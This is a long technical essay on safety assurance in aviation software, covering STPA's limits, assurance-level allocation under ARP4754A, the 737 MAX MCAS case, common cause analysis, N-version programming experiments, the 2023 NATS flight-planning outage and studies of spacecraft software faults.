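How well STPA works depends a lot on the analyst, who has to decide what goes in the diagram, which contexts to consider and which causes to pursue. When people have repeated their own STPA analyses later, the two sets of results have agreed only weakly to moderately, although other systems-based methods did no better. Leveson and Thomas reply that analysts can catch some mistakes in later steps. An analyst who wrongly labels a command as feedback will skip it in the third step, but will examine in the fourth what happens if that feedback is late or missing. This does not help if the analyst leaves the connection out of the diagram altogether.

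It is also hard to know when an analysis is finished. In the third step, a diagram with 14 commands gives a fixed 56 combinations of command and type to check, but each combination can be hazardous in several contexts, and each unsafe control action can have any number of causes. *STPA Step 4* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way of building scenarios, to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps. This should make omissions easier to notice, but it cannot guarantee that there are none. FMEA cannot guarantee this either, as the unforeseen spikes on the A330 showed.

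Another objection is that STPA gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas answer that probabilities make sense only for random events, and that software and people do not behave randomly. The lander's software would have made the same mistake every time it received the same signals. They add that the figures can be far off even for hardware, citing a manufacturer that calculated its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

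This is a good reason to distrust a failure rate for software, but designers still have to decide which problems to work on first. STPA links every unsafe control action to a loss, so they can start with the worst losses. But if two scenarios both end in a crash, STPA doesn't show whether one is a thousand times more likely. Engineers using FMEA try to account for this by scoring each failure for severity, likelihood and how easily someone would detect its cause. They can also use STPA to find scenarios, then use fault trees to estimate the probability of those that involve hardware wearing out.

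Finally, supporters of STPA have run many of the comparisons. Leveson and her colleagues compared it with the aviation industry's standard methods on a wheel brake system and reported that it found hazards the others had missed, particularly ones involving software and people. Abdulkhaleq was developing his own STPA-based method and software tool for his doctorate. He and Wagner took precautions, such as assigning students to groups at random and not telling them the hypotheses. But supporters may still teach their preferred method better or choose systems that suit it. In a more convincing test, experienced teams would analyze a system with known hazards, each using the method it knows best, and outsiders would judge the results.

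### Standing in car and aircraft standards

The car industry has formal guidance on STPA in two documents from 2022, neither of which requires the method. SAE International, which writes standards for cars and aircraft, published recommended practices for STPA. ISO 21448, a standard on vehicle hazards that arise without a failure, gives STPA as an example of a suitable analysis.

Civil aviation relies more on the older methods. ARP 4761, the industry's guidance on safety assessment, is built around functional hazard assessment, fault trees, FMEA and common cause analysis. Fleming and Leveson note that certification of shared aircraft computers typically uses FMEA. An aircraft manufacturer can use STPA as well, but still needs other methods to produce the failure probabilities the FAA expects.

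## Independence claims that lower assurance levels

Aviation engineers use fault trees to estimate probabilities and to find which functions would have to go wrong together to cause a disaster. If at least two would have to go wrong, and the manufacturer can show that the two are unlikely to share a mistake, the manufacturer may develop one or both to a lower assurance level. The money this saves depends on how differently people specified and built the functions, whereas partitioning saves money by limiting what one component can do to another while they run.

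### Functions, items and failure sets

The rules treat a function separately from whatever carries it out. A function is an intended behaviour, such as reporting the aircraft's weight. An item is a piece of hardware or software that engineers analyse as a single unit, such as the program that calculates the weight. Each has its own level, and EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2025), the European regulator's guidance for higher-risk drones, repeats the industry's definitions:

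- The function development assurance level (FDAL) is the rigour of the development assurance work on a function.
- The item development assurance level (IDAL) is the rigour of that work on an item. For software, it is the DO-178C level.

The FDAL governs the work that should catch mistakes in a function's requirements, such as letting the weight estimate freeze while the crew dumps fuel. The IDAL applies to mistakes in the item, such as storing the weight in too few bits.

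A functional failure set is a smallest group of functions or items that would cause a given failure condition if they all went wrong. In the running example, the flight-control function could cause the loss of the aircraft if it used a badly wrong weight. If nothing checks the weight, the weight function is a functional failure set by itself.

Suppose the designers add a check that compares the reported weight with the estimate from airspeed and angle of attack suggested earlier. If the two are far apart, the flight-control function switches to cruder settings that are safe at any weight. The set then has two members, because the weight function has to report a wrong weight and the check has to miss it. This can lower the weight function's assurance level from Level A to Level C.

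Members can go wrong through development errors as well as breakages. Syiad Al-Duri, commenting on a European proposal about assurance levels, thought the term "failure condition" obscured this, since an error in several identical systems could cause a catastrophe without any failure. In its *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017), EASA kept the term because industry standards use it.

### The options for a catastrophic condition

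SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2010), which engineers call ARP4754A, offers two options when the members of a set are independent. Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues, in *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels*, restate them as general rules. For a catastrophic condition, they work out as follows:

| Members of the set | Lowest levels allowed |
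|---|---|
| One member, or several that are not independent | A |
| Independent members, option 1 | A for one member, C for the others |
| Independent members, option 2 | B for two members, C for the others |

Each of the "others" must also meet the level appropriate to the worst effect an error in it could have by itself, according to *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (Beland, 2008), a Boeing engineer's presentation of the draft. For example, Level C would be too low for the weight function if an error in it could cause a hazardous condition by itself.

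For a hazardous condition, each level in the table drops by one. A single member needs Level B, and independent members need either B and D or C and C.

The committee that revised the standard wanted to correct several bad habits. Beland reported that engineers had not always based the first choice of level on rigorous safety analysis and had often wrongly linked levels to probabilities. Some reviewers misunderstood the draft and thought two Level B items could replace a Level A function, but developers still have to develop and integrate the overall function at Level A.

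However many times engineers divide a Level A function, the standard requires each set to contain at least one A or two Bs. This rule prevents another danger, which Beland jokingly called "DALgebra", where engineers reason that if two Bs can make an A, and two Cs can make a B, then four Cs can make an A.

In December 2023, SAE revised its guidance as ARP4754B, which leaves the detailed rules for assigning levels to ARP4761A, the revised guidance on safety assessment. Europe publishes both documents under its own numbers, and EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) lets manufacturers use either the SAE or the European version of ARP4754B.

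### What each kind of independence earns

Functional independence means that two functions differ enough that one mistake in the requirements is unlikely to affect both. Item development independence means that two items are developed differently enough that one mistake in design or coding is unlikely to affect both. A design can have both kinds of independence, only one of them, or neither. The table applies Beland's account of these four cases to the weight function and the weight check.

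| Independence shown | FDALs | IDALs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | A and C, or B and B | A and C, or B and B |
| Functional only | A and C, or B and B | A for any item the two have in common |
| Item development only | A and A | A and C, or B and B |
| Neither | A and A | A and A |

The "functional only" case arises if, for example, both programs use the same mathematical library. Their requirements differ, but one error in the library could make the weight wrong and make the check accept it, so the library needs Level A. The "item development only" case arises if two teams write separate programs from one set of requirements.

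Even with both kinds of independence, the manufacturer has to consider the FDALs and IDALs together. Suppose it gives the weight function an FDAL of A and the check an FDAL of C, but gives the weight function's software an IDAL of C and the check's software an IDAL of A. The FDALs and the IDALs each look correct by themselves. But a coding error in the weight function could combine with a requirements error in the check, both from Level C work. Beland warned engineers to look for such combinations and reassign the levels if they find one.

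Manufacturers often assign the higher assurance level to the simpler member. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes a typical arrangement in which a simple monitor is at Level A and the complex function it checks is at Level C. The simple member may not need software. EASA accepts that full testing and analysis of a mechanical part can give as much confidence as Level A, so an interlock like the one Leveson suggested for the chemical reactor might qualify.

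The DO-178C objectives listed earlier give a rough idea of the saving for two programs:

| Software levels | Total objectives | Objectives needing an independent checker |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 142 | 66 |
| B and B | 138 | 42 |
| A and C | 133 | 41 |

Most of the saving comes from less independent checking and easier tests at lower levels. Sorokos and colleagues use illustrative costs of 50 for Level A, 40 for B and 20 for C. On those figures, two As cost 100, two Bs cost 80, and an A with a C costs 70.

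A real function usually belongs to many failure sets and has to satisfy the rules for all of them. Sorokos and colleagues give an example with four possible failures, here all in sets that lead to a catastrophe:

1. The first failure is enough by itself, so its function needs Level A.
2. The first and second together form a set. The first is already at A, so the second can be at C.
3. The second and third form another set. The second is at C, so the third needs A.
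4. The last set contains the second, third and fourth. The third is at A, so the fourth can be at C.

The total is 140, compared with 200 if every function were at Level A. Large systems can have hundreds of thousands of possible assignments, so Sorokos and colleagues wrote software to search for a cheap one. In a later thesis, *Generation of Model-Based Safety Arguments from Automatically Allocated Safety Integrity Levels* (2017), Sorokos notes that the options apply only if the members are independent. If analysts overlook something that two functions share when they do the failure analysis, the software may recommend levels that are too low for both.

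Partitioning does not establish either kind of independence, because two copies of a program contain the same errors even in separate partitions. Different programs may still need partitions to keep the weight function from overwriting the check, and the partitioning mechanism must then meet Level A.

### How different is different enough

Senior experts from the Brazilian, European, US and Canadian aviation authorities spent about three years, until April 2025, trying to agree on how to treat errors that defeat assumed independence. Their report, the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, says that two functions are independent only if their intended behaviours are sufficiently different. Writing the same requirement as text and again as a diagram or computer model does not create two functions,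 and putting the requirements in separate documents makes little difference.

The authorities found it difficult to set clear criteria for "sufficiently different", so they listed features that can help, such as different or simpler behaviour, fewer sensors, and a different way of handling the signals. They recommend making the second function simpler or more limited than the first.

The weight check shows why a general rule is hard to write. Suppose the weight function adds the fuel in the tanks to the weight of the empty aircraft and its cargo. The designers could build the check in at least three ways:

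| How the check gets its weight | What it shares with the weight function | Would it notice 40 tonnes of missing cargo? |
|---|---|---|
| A second team programs the same calculation | All the requirements and data | No |
| It starts from the take-off weight and subtracts the fuel the engines have burned | The cargo figures | No |
| It uses the airspeed and the angle of attack | Very little | Yes |

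The second version has different requirements and uses different fuel sensors, so it could reasonably count as a different function. It would catch a faulty fuel gauge, but both functions start from the same cargo figures, so the difference does not help with an error in those figures. The independence claim has to specify which errors the two functions are unlikely to share.

Even in the third version, the two functions might share a mistake. Suppose the system engineers tell both teams that nobody uses the weight while the crew is dumping fuel. The weight function then freezes its estimate during a dump, and the check suspends its comparison. The functions work in different ways, but both sets of requirements contain the same false assumption because it came from the system level. The Level A work on the overall function is supposed to catch it.

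Item development independence protects against only some errors. The authorities give the example of two channels whose software is built with different compilers. This protects against a fault in one compiler, but not against an error in source code or requirements the channels share.

The A330's flight control computers had item independence without functional independence, because different teams programmed their two channels from one specification. Airbus designed the aircraft long before ARP4754A, but that standard would not have allowed a lower FDAL for this arrangement, which is the correct result. Even so, the error that led to the dives on Qantas flight 72 got through the most demanding development process of its day, which is a reason to doubt that Level A work alone is enough.

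Analysts check independence claims with common cause analysis, which looks for single errors or events that could defeat several safeguards at once.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise more at high angles of attack. To compensate, it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail. False activations of MCAS contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

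In 2019, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report on the Lion Air crash. The left angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 21° too high, and MCAS, which used only that sensor on the flight, pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly corrected this, but the crew lost control about 12 minutes after take-off.

Boeing had classified an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "major". It reasoned that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, and that they could counter the movement by pulling back on the control column. The FAA accepted this. The committee found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong.

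Four of the decisions in this case affect the argument about independence in different ways:

| Decision | Consequence | Hazard classification or independence? |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing classified the condition as major | It did not have to do the detailed failure analyses required for worse conditions | Classification |
| Boeing relied on pilots to counter MCAS | The classification was too low if they did not respond as expected | Both |
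| MCAS used one sensor at a time | One false reading was enough to activate it | Independence, but the classification made it acceptable |
| Boeing raised the limit on each movement from 0.6° to 2.5° for low-speed flight | A false activation could do more than in the original design | Classification |

The classification came first and affected most of what followed. If Boeing had classified the condition as catastrophic, the ban on single failures with catastrophic effects would have ruled out the single sensor, whatever the assurance levels. The four authorities would likewise reject any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, before considering whether it tolerated development errors.

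Boeing was in effect relying on MCAS and the pilots' response not failing together. If the pilots had been equipment in a functional failure set, Boeing would have had to show that no single fault could affect both them and MCAS. But Boeing counted the pilots' response when judging the severity of an MCAS failure, so the response did not appear as a separate member of the set.

The crew's response was not independent of the fault, because the false angle-of-attack reading that activated MCAS also set off the stick shaker and made the captain's airspeed and altitude disagree with the first officer's. The crew had to deal with all of this while MCAS kept moving the stabiliser. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed could have helped, but Boeing had not enabled it correctly. The pilots' manuals also did not describe MCAS.

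The higher limit also understates how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, because MCAS reset when a pilot used the electric switches to correct the stabiliser and could move it again about five seconds later. The Indonesian investigators found that Boeing's simulator tests for the hazard assessment had not included a movement to the full 2.5°, and that nobody had evaluated the combined effects of repeated activations and the other warnings.

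The FAA also convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, with experts from NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function. It recommended assessing functions at the level of the whole aircraft instead of piece by piece.

A higher assurance level for the software would probably not have prevented the crashes by itself, because MCAS did what its requirements specified. More rigorous work on the function might have helped if it had led someone to question the single sensor or the assumptions about pilots. The case is therefore stronger evidence against optimistic hazard classification than against the ARP4754A options. But it shows how a manufacturer can rely on a safeguard without having to defend its independence.

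Congress passed a law on aircraft certification in 2020. As Congress instructed, FAA guidance now emphasises that manufacturers should clearly document failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them. The 2025 report by the four authorities gives crew action only limited credit against development errors. On the 737 MAX, MCAS now compares both sensors, turns off if they disagree by too much, and activates only once each time the angle of attack gets too high.

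### The service record as a defence

Manufacturers and regulators broadly accept that a good architecture can justify lower assurance levels. When EASA revised its guidance in 2017, Airbus asked the agency to acknowledge this, and the proposed text already allowed manufacturers to take architecture into account. The practice predates 2010. Beland noted that the original 1996 edition of ARP4754 also permitted less rigorous work where the architecture limited the effects of errors.

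Defenders can point out that computers have controlled the flight of airliners for decades and that software errors have very rarely caused accidents. Investigators did not attribute any of the aircraft accidents described so far to a component given a lower assurance level because of a false claim of independence.

There is also a good argument that architecture can provide protection that more reviews and tests cannot. Reviews and tests help developers find errors, but a second, different function can protect the aircraft from errors that nobody found. According to Beland, regulators may scrutinize a manufacturer more closely if it relies on a single Level A member, although the rules permit this.

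The record is too short to settle the question for catastrophic conditions. Showing with 95% confidence that an event happens less than once in a billion flight hours requires about three billion flight hours without one. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft considered earlier, flying 3,000 hours each a year, would take 1,000 years. Pooling different aircraft gives more hours, but a good record on one design is weak evidence that the functions on another are independent.

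It is also hard to tell how much of the record is due to this practice, because backup systems, trained crews and conservative designs prevent accidents too. Manufacturers seldom publish the levels they assign, so outsiders cannot compare aircraft that used the options with aircraft that did not. The four authorities accept service history as a justification in only a few cases, usually for a component rather than a whole system.

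Regulators expect manufacturers both to prevent errors through careful development and to design aircraft that tolerate the errors that remain, and they do not accept either as a substitute for the other. The ARP4754A options do allow some substitution, since a manufacturer that shows independence may do less rigorous development work, though not below Level C.

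## Common cause analysis and its limits

Common cause analysis, the search for single errors or events that could defeat several safeguards at once, is the conventional answer to hazards that cross boundaries. ARP 4761 divides it into three parts:

| Part | What engineers look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zonal safety analysis | Equipment that could harm its neighbours in the same area of the aircraft | A galley sink leaks onto computers in the bay below |
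| Particular risks analysis | A specific event that could damage several systems | Fragments of a burst engine cut the pipes of two hydraulic systems |
| Common mode analysis | One fault or mistake that could affect several supposedly independent elements | Two computers run programs with the same bug |

Zonal and particular risks analysis can reveal interactions that a diagram of commands and feedback leaves out. For example, engineers who ask what a burst tyre might hit have a good chance of noticing a fuel tank above it, like the one on Concorde.

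The usual remedy is to keep redundant systems physically apart, but this is not always possible. In the 2025 report by four aviation authorities, the Certification Management Team notes that the airframe may be too cramped, and that moving a system away from one danger may expose it to another. Regulators can then accept a design that takes all practical precautions.

### Taking a claim through a questionnaire

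Common mode analysis starts from a list of independence claims. The 2023 revision of ARP 4761 includes a general table of possible common causes, which each manufacturer adapts into a questionnaire for its own project. Engineers answer the questionnaire for every claim and record what a shared error would do and what would limit the damage.

Take the claim that the weight check, which uses airspeed and angle of attack, is independent of the weight function. A short, invented questionnaire might look like this:

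| Source of error | Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Did both teams start from any of the same assumptions? | Both heard that nobody uses the weight during a fuel dump | The claim fails during a fuel dump |
| Software | Do the programs share code or tools? | They share a compiler | One compiler error could affect both |
| Hardware | Do they share a type of processor? | They run on the same processor | One design error in it could affect both |
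| Installation | Could somebody connect both to the wrong sensors? | Their sensors and plugs are different | No problem found |
| Maintenance | Could one slip by a technician affect both? | Both read the aircraft's details from one data file | Loading another model's file could make both wrong |

Partitions would not solve any of the four problems in the table.

The compiler and the processor are easy to find because they appear on parts lists. The assumption about fuel dumps is much harder to find, because the engineer who fills in that row has to know about something that both teams took for granted and may never have written down.

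### Why separately written programs fail together

An obvious way to reduce the risk that two programs share a bug is to have different people write them. In N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s, several teams write programs from the same specification. The programs run in parallel on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority answer. With only two programs, the system can detect a disagreement but can't tell which program is right. Airbus used two programs in the A310's slat and flap system, which disconnected if they disagreed. Railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, also relied on two programs and turned red if they disagreed.

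If the versions failed independently, two programs that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in a million uses. Some supporters hoped that voting would let developers test each version less, and one suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program checked a set of radar echoes against 15 conditions, such as whether the echoes fitted inside a circle of a given size, and then decided whether to launch an interceptor.

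Every program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out faults the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average was about 700 failures in the million tests. But programs often failed on the same test:

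| Programs that failed on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened about 126 times. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. Shared teaching does not explain it either, because the shared faults they first analysed all involved programs from both universities.

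The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision, and half a degree and one degree both have cosines that round to 1.000. Other programmers had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases.

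### Criticism of the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading supporter of N-version programming, said the experiment measured only the quality of a "casual programming process". He and several former students argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they had found 82 faults before acceptance, including only one identical pair, and one more identical pair afterwards.

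In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA study with published failure rates. They also said that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The study of six programs had not tested for independence. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs for it and, like Knight and Leveson, found that they did not fail independently.

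The critics had a better point about the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted the voting system as failing whenever most of its programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. The two replied that a system has also failed if it gives no answer when one is needed. Which side is right depends on the system. When the answers differ, a voter can detect the disagreement. A railway signal can then turn red, but an aircraft's flight controls have to keep working.

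Short programs by students are also weak evidence about certified aircraft software. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) notes a similar weakness in a later study of over 36,000 programs from a programming website. It concludes that N-version programming offers some benefit, but less than it would if the versions failed independently.

The 1986 experiment supports the same conclusion. A voting system made of three randomly chosen programs failed on about 40 tests in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the system would have failed on about one.

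### Eckhardt and Lee's model

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained mathematically why teams that never communicate can still produce programs that fail together: some inputs are harder to handle than others.

For a given input, let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on it. The teams work separately, so two versions both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives the chance that they fail together:

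E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average and Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how much θ differs between inputs. The first term, (E[θ])², is the probability that two versions both fail if their failures are independent. The variance is never negative, so the true probability is higher unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.1, and no version ever fails on the rest:

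- A single version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.
- Independence would give 0.001² = 0.000001 for two versions, or one in a million.
- The model gives 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

Joint failures are therefore 100 times as common as they would be if the versions failed independently. If one version has failed, the input must be hard, so the other version has a one in 10 chance of failing on it too, rather than one in 1,000. The second version is still worth having, because both versions fail together only a tenth as often as a single version fails.

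Voting can also increase the chance of failure. On an input where a single version fails with probability θ = 0.6, for example, at least two out of three versions fail about 65% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee's journal paper (1985) includes a condition under which several versions are better than one.

The formula assumes that every version comes from the same pool of possible programs. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends it to versions developed by different methods, which are less likely to fail together. If the inputs that are hard for one method are all easy for the other, the two versions might never fail together. This is a good argument for functional independence. For example, missing cargo causes errors in the weight function but not in the weight check, while turbulence might do the reverse.

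Writing a program several times used to be too expensive for most developers. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started to experiment with it again because language models can write programs cheaply. Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to these programs too, and versions from one model may well fail on the same inputs.

Engineers cannot use the formula to calculate how often two particular flight programs will fail together, because nobody knows θ for every input. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

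### The authorities' method for common mode errors

The four authorities do not ask manufacturers for such a calculation. The Certification Management Team calls careful development "minimisation" and designing for the errors that remain "tolerance". It expects both, and its 2025 report sets out a method for assessing tolerance:

1. Engineers draw an error tree for each catastrophic failure condition. It resembles a fault tree, but its basic events are mistakes in requirements, software or hardware design, and it contains no probabilities.
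2. They list the errors and combinations of errors that would cause the condition.
3. For each combination, they ask whether one mistake could produce all of it, and what would contain the effects.
4. They also start from shared resources and work upwards, because a tree that starts from the catastrophe can miss these.
5. If one mistake could still cause a catastrophe, they add protection where this is feasible and justify any exposure that remains.

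The authorities illustrate the method with an invented flap system that has two lanes. The command lane drives the flaps. The monitor lane has to give its permission, and it also reports faults. Three of their combinations show how the method works:

| Combination | Could one mistake cause both? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A requirements error stops the flap motor, and another stops the cockpit warning | Not realistically, because different suppliers developed different functions | Acceptable |
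| Identical chips in both lanes send the flight controls a wrong flap position | Yes | Acceptable, because a checksum exposes the error and the flight controls use a safe value |
| The monitor lane fails to release the flap brakes, and also fails to notice that the flaps are not responding | Yes, because one processor does both jobs | Not acceptable |

The checksum helps because the software calculates it before the data reach the chips. Separate partitions for the two jobs would not help in the rejected design, because both jobs would still depend on the same faulty processor.

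Engineers also have to choose how finely to divide the system. If they treat a flight control computer as one function, they may not see that a single mistake could disable both the normal mode and the switch to the backup mode. If they divide it into individual filters and limiters, each piece may look simple enough to test completely. But the authorities warn that the potential for error lies "perhaps mostly" in the "interactions and integration" between the pieces. Leveson makes a similar argument.

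The authorities accept that full tolerance may be impractical for the most complex systems, such as computerised flight controls. They ask manufacturers to reduce the remaining exposure as far as practical, and advise them to involve regulators early because the assessment is "inherently subjective". A subjective assessment leaves room for disagreement, but a numerical limit would not help much if nobody could show that a design met it.

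Redundant computers can still fail together in a mature design. As a China Airlines A330 touched down at Taipei in June 2020, its three primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and the crew braked manually, stopping about 30 feet before the end of the runway. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the software had supported over 8.7 million flight cycles without any other problem of this type.

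### The UK flight-planning failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the UK's air traffic control company, NATS, lost the system that automatically processes flight plans. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the UK's Civil Aviation Authority set up, gives this sequence:

1. An airline files a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, adds extra waypoints (named points along the route) and sends the plan to NATS.
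2. NATS's software looks for the point where the flight leaves UK airspace. It rejects the first two candidates because they are not in the airline's original plan.
3. The next candidate is DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan does contain DVL, but there it stands for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
4. The software now has a flight that leaves UK airspace before entering it. It treats the data as corrupt and shuts down to avoid misleading air traffic controllers.
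5. The backup takes over, receives the same plan and shuts down too. About 20 seconds have passed since the plan arrived.

Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 800 or so at busy times, so NATS restricted flights. There were no safety incidents, but the disruption affected over 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million.

The primary and backup systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds. But like the two inertial units on Ariane 5, they ran the same software on the same hardware, so a flight plan that stopped one would stop the other.

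A common mode questionnaire would have exposed this immediately, but NATS already knew about it. It had provided the backup mainly to cover hardware failures. An earlier outage, in December 2014, had also begun when two of its servers running identical software both shut down.

NATS accepted the weakness because of the cost of removing it, and uses different software only in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. Engineers following the 2025 method would not have examined the flight-planning system either if they had classified its loss as less than catastrophic. A common mode analysis can identify a weakness, but somebody still has to decide whether the consequences justify the cost of fixing it.

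It is hard to know whether a separately written backup would have worked. NATS had described how to handle duplicate waypoint names, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, accidentally left that logic out. A second team might have included it, but Frequentis Comsoft said the coding had been more complicated than expected, so it could have struggled with the same part.

The software's 2018 version had the same gap in its logic, but it also had a check that would have sent the plan to staff and let the system continue. Frequentis Comsoft left this check out when it rewrote the software in 2021. Ashmore and colleagues suggest that running an older version alongside the current one can be an easy way to get some diversity. That might have worked on the day, but the rewrite was for a new airspace structure, so the old version might have mishandled other plans.

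A simpler safeguard would have kept the backup from processing a plan that had just stopped the primary. Frequentis Comsoft agreed in hindsight that the designers should have done this. NATS defended the shutdown, saying the software could not determine whether one plan or many were affected. The panel still thought the system should have been designed to set such data aside.

Testing had not exposed the problem. NATS found that the plan needed six particular features to cause the shutdown, and said testing every combination was not feasible. The system had already processed over 15 million plans.

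A second problem delayed the recovery. NATS's message system kept each plan in a queue until the flight-planning software confirmed processing it. The software shut down before it could confirm the plan, so the plan stayed at the front of the queue. Each time the two systems reconnected, the message system sent the same plan and the software shut down again. The panel found that both systems were operating as designed.

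NATS's engineers knew each system well but did not understand how the systems worked together. The engineers contacted Frequentis Comsoft after about four hours, and the company estimates it found the solution within 30 minutes.

### Which hazards the analysis can miss

Common mode analysis is poorly suited to finding problems like this loop. It starts from claims that certain elements are independent, and nobody claimed that the message system and the flight-planning software were independent, since one existed to supply the other. The table gives a rough judgement of how the analysis would have dealt with this and other cases:

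| Case | Would common cause analysis have raised it? |
|---|---|
| Concorde's tyre and fuel tank | Probably, as a particular risk |
| Identical sensors freezing on the Lufthansa A321 | Probably, as a common mode |
| Toyota's fail-safes in the task they were guarding | Probably, as a common mode |
| Weight function and weight check both ignoring fuel dumps | Only if somebody noticed the shared assumption |
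| Flap controller changing the meaning of "extended" | Probably not, because the display depends on the controller |
| Reactor computer responding to the oil warning | Probably not, because the danger came from one computer following its instructions |
| Message system resending the same flight plan | Probably not, because neither system was a backup for the other |

A defender of the conventional approach could reply that the last three cases involve mistakes in the whole system's requirements. The authorities tell manufacturers to consider requirements errors at every level, including the whole aircraft. An error tree for the running example could therefore include "requirements error in the weight function".

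The engineers would not learn from that entry that the weight freezes during a fuel dump, but they might not need to know. The authorities value tolerance because it protects against unknown errors, and they recommend putting it at a high level in the design. Suppose a monitor compares the aircraft's pitch response with the response expected from the pilot's stick input, and switches to simpler controls if the difference is too large. It could detect the effects of a frozen weight, missing cargo or corrupted memory even if nobody had predicted them.

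A monitor can sometimes protect against an unsafe interaction that engineers have not found. But they still have to know which behaviour is unsafe, and the monitor must leave enough time to recover. The monitor also adds interactions of its own. Over Überlingen, the collision-avoidance equipment created the danger that the two crews would follow different safeguards, which a check for shared errors would not have revealed.

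## Where safety-related software faults come from

Most of the accidents described so far began with a flawed requirement or a misunderstanding between teams, rather than a coding error. That could reflect which accidents people choose to write about. Researchers have sorted hundreds of error reports, many from spacecraft, by origin to find out how common each kind of mistake is. The results support Leveson's view that requirements and interfaces are a major source of dangerous faults. But the proportions vary a lot between studies, and knowing a fault's origin is not enough to tell whether isolation would contain it.

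### Voyager and Galileo

The best-known study is *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993). Robyn Lutz of JPL examined 387 software errors that engineers had found in two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo, during integration and system testing. In these late stages, engineers join the components and test them together. Of these errors, 209 were safety-related (87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo), meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. Both spacecraft were uncrewed, so the main danger was to the mission.

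Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the development process that made the mistake likely. For example, if the weight function sends pounds to a flight-control function that works in kilograms, the human mistake might be a programmer misreading the interface specification, and the process weakness might be that the two teams never talked.

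The program faults fell into four main types, shown here with invented examples.

| Type | What is wrong | Example in the weight function |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The software does a required job incorrectly | It adds the fuel in one tank twice |
| Operating | The software omits something it needs to do | It never checks whether a fuel reading is possible |
| Conditional | A condition or limit has the wrong value | It rejects any weight above 150 tonnes, when the limit should be 250 |
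| Interface | The software interacts incorrectly with another component | It sends pounds instead of kilograms |

Behavioural faults alone accounted for 52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo. Conditional faults were more often safety-related (73%) than errors overall (54%). Lutz found few ordinary coding defects, where a programmer understands the job but makes a mistake in the code.

In the second step, Lutz found that the main human mistake behind the behavioural, operating and conditional faults was failing to recognise or understand a requirement. In nearly half of those safety-related cases, a requirement was missing. The behavioural faults look like coding errors at first because the software did not do what its functional requirements specified. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers.

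The finding about requirements therefore depends on judgements about what programmers had understood, which are harder to check than what the program did.

### Seven spacecraft in flight

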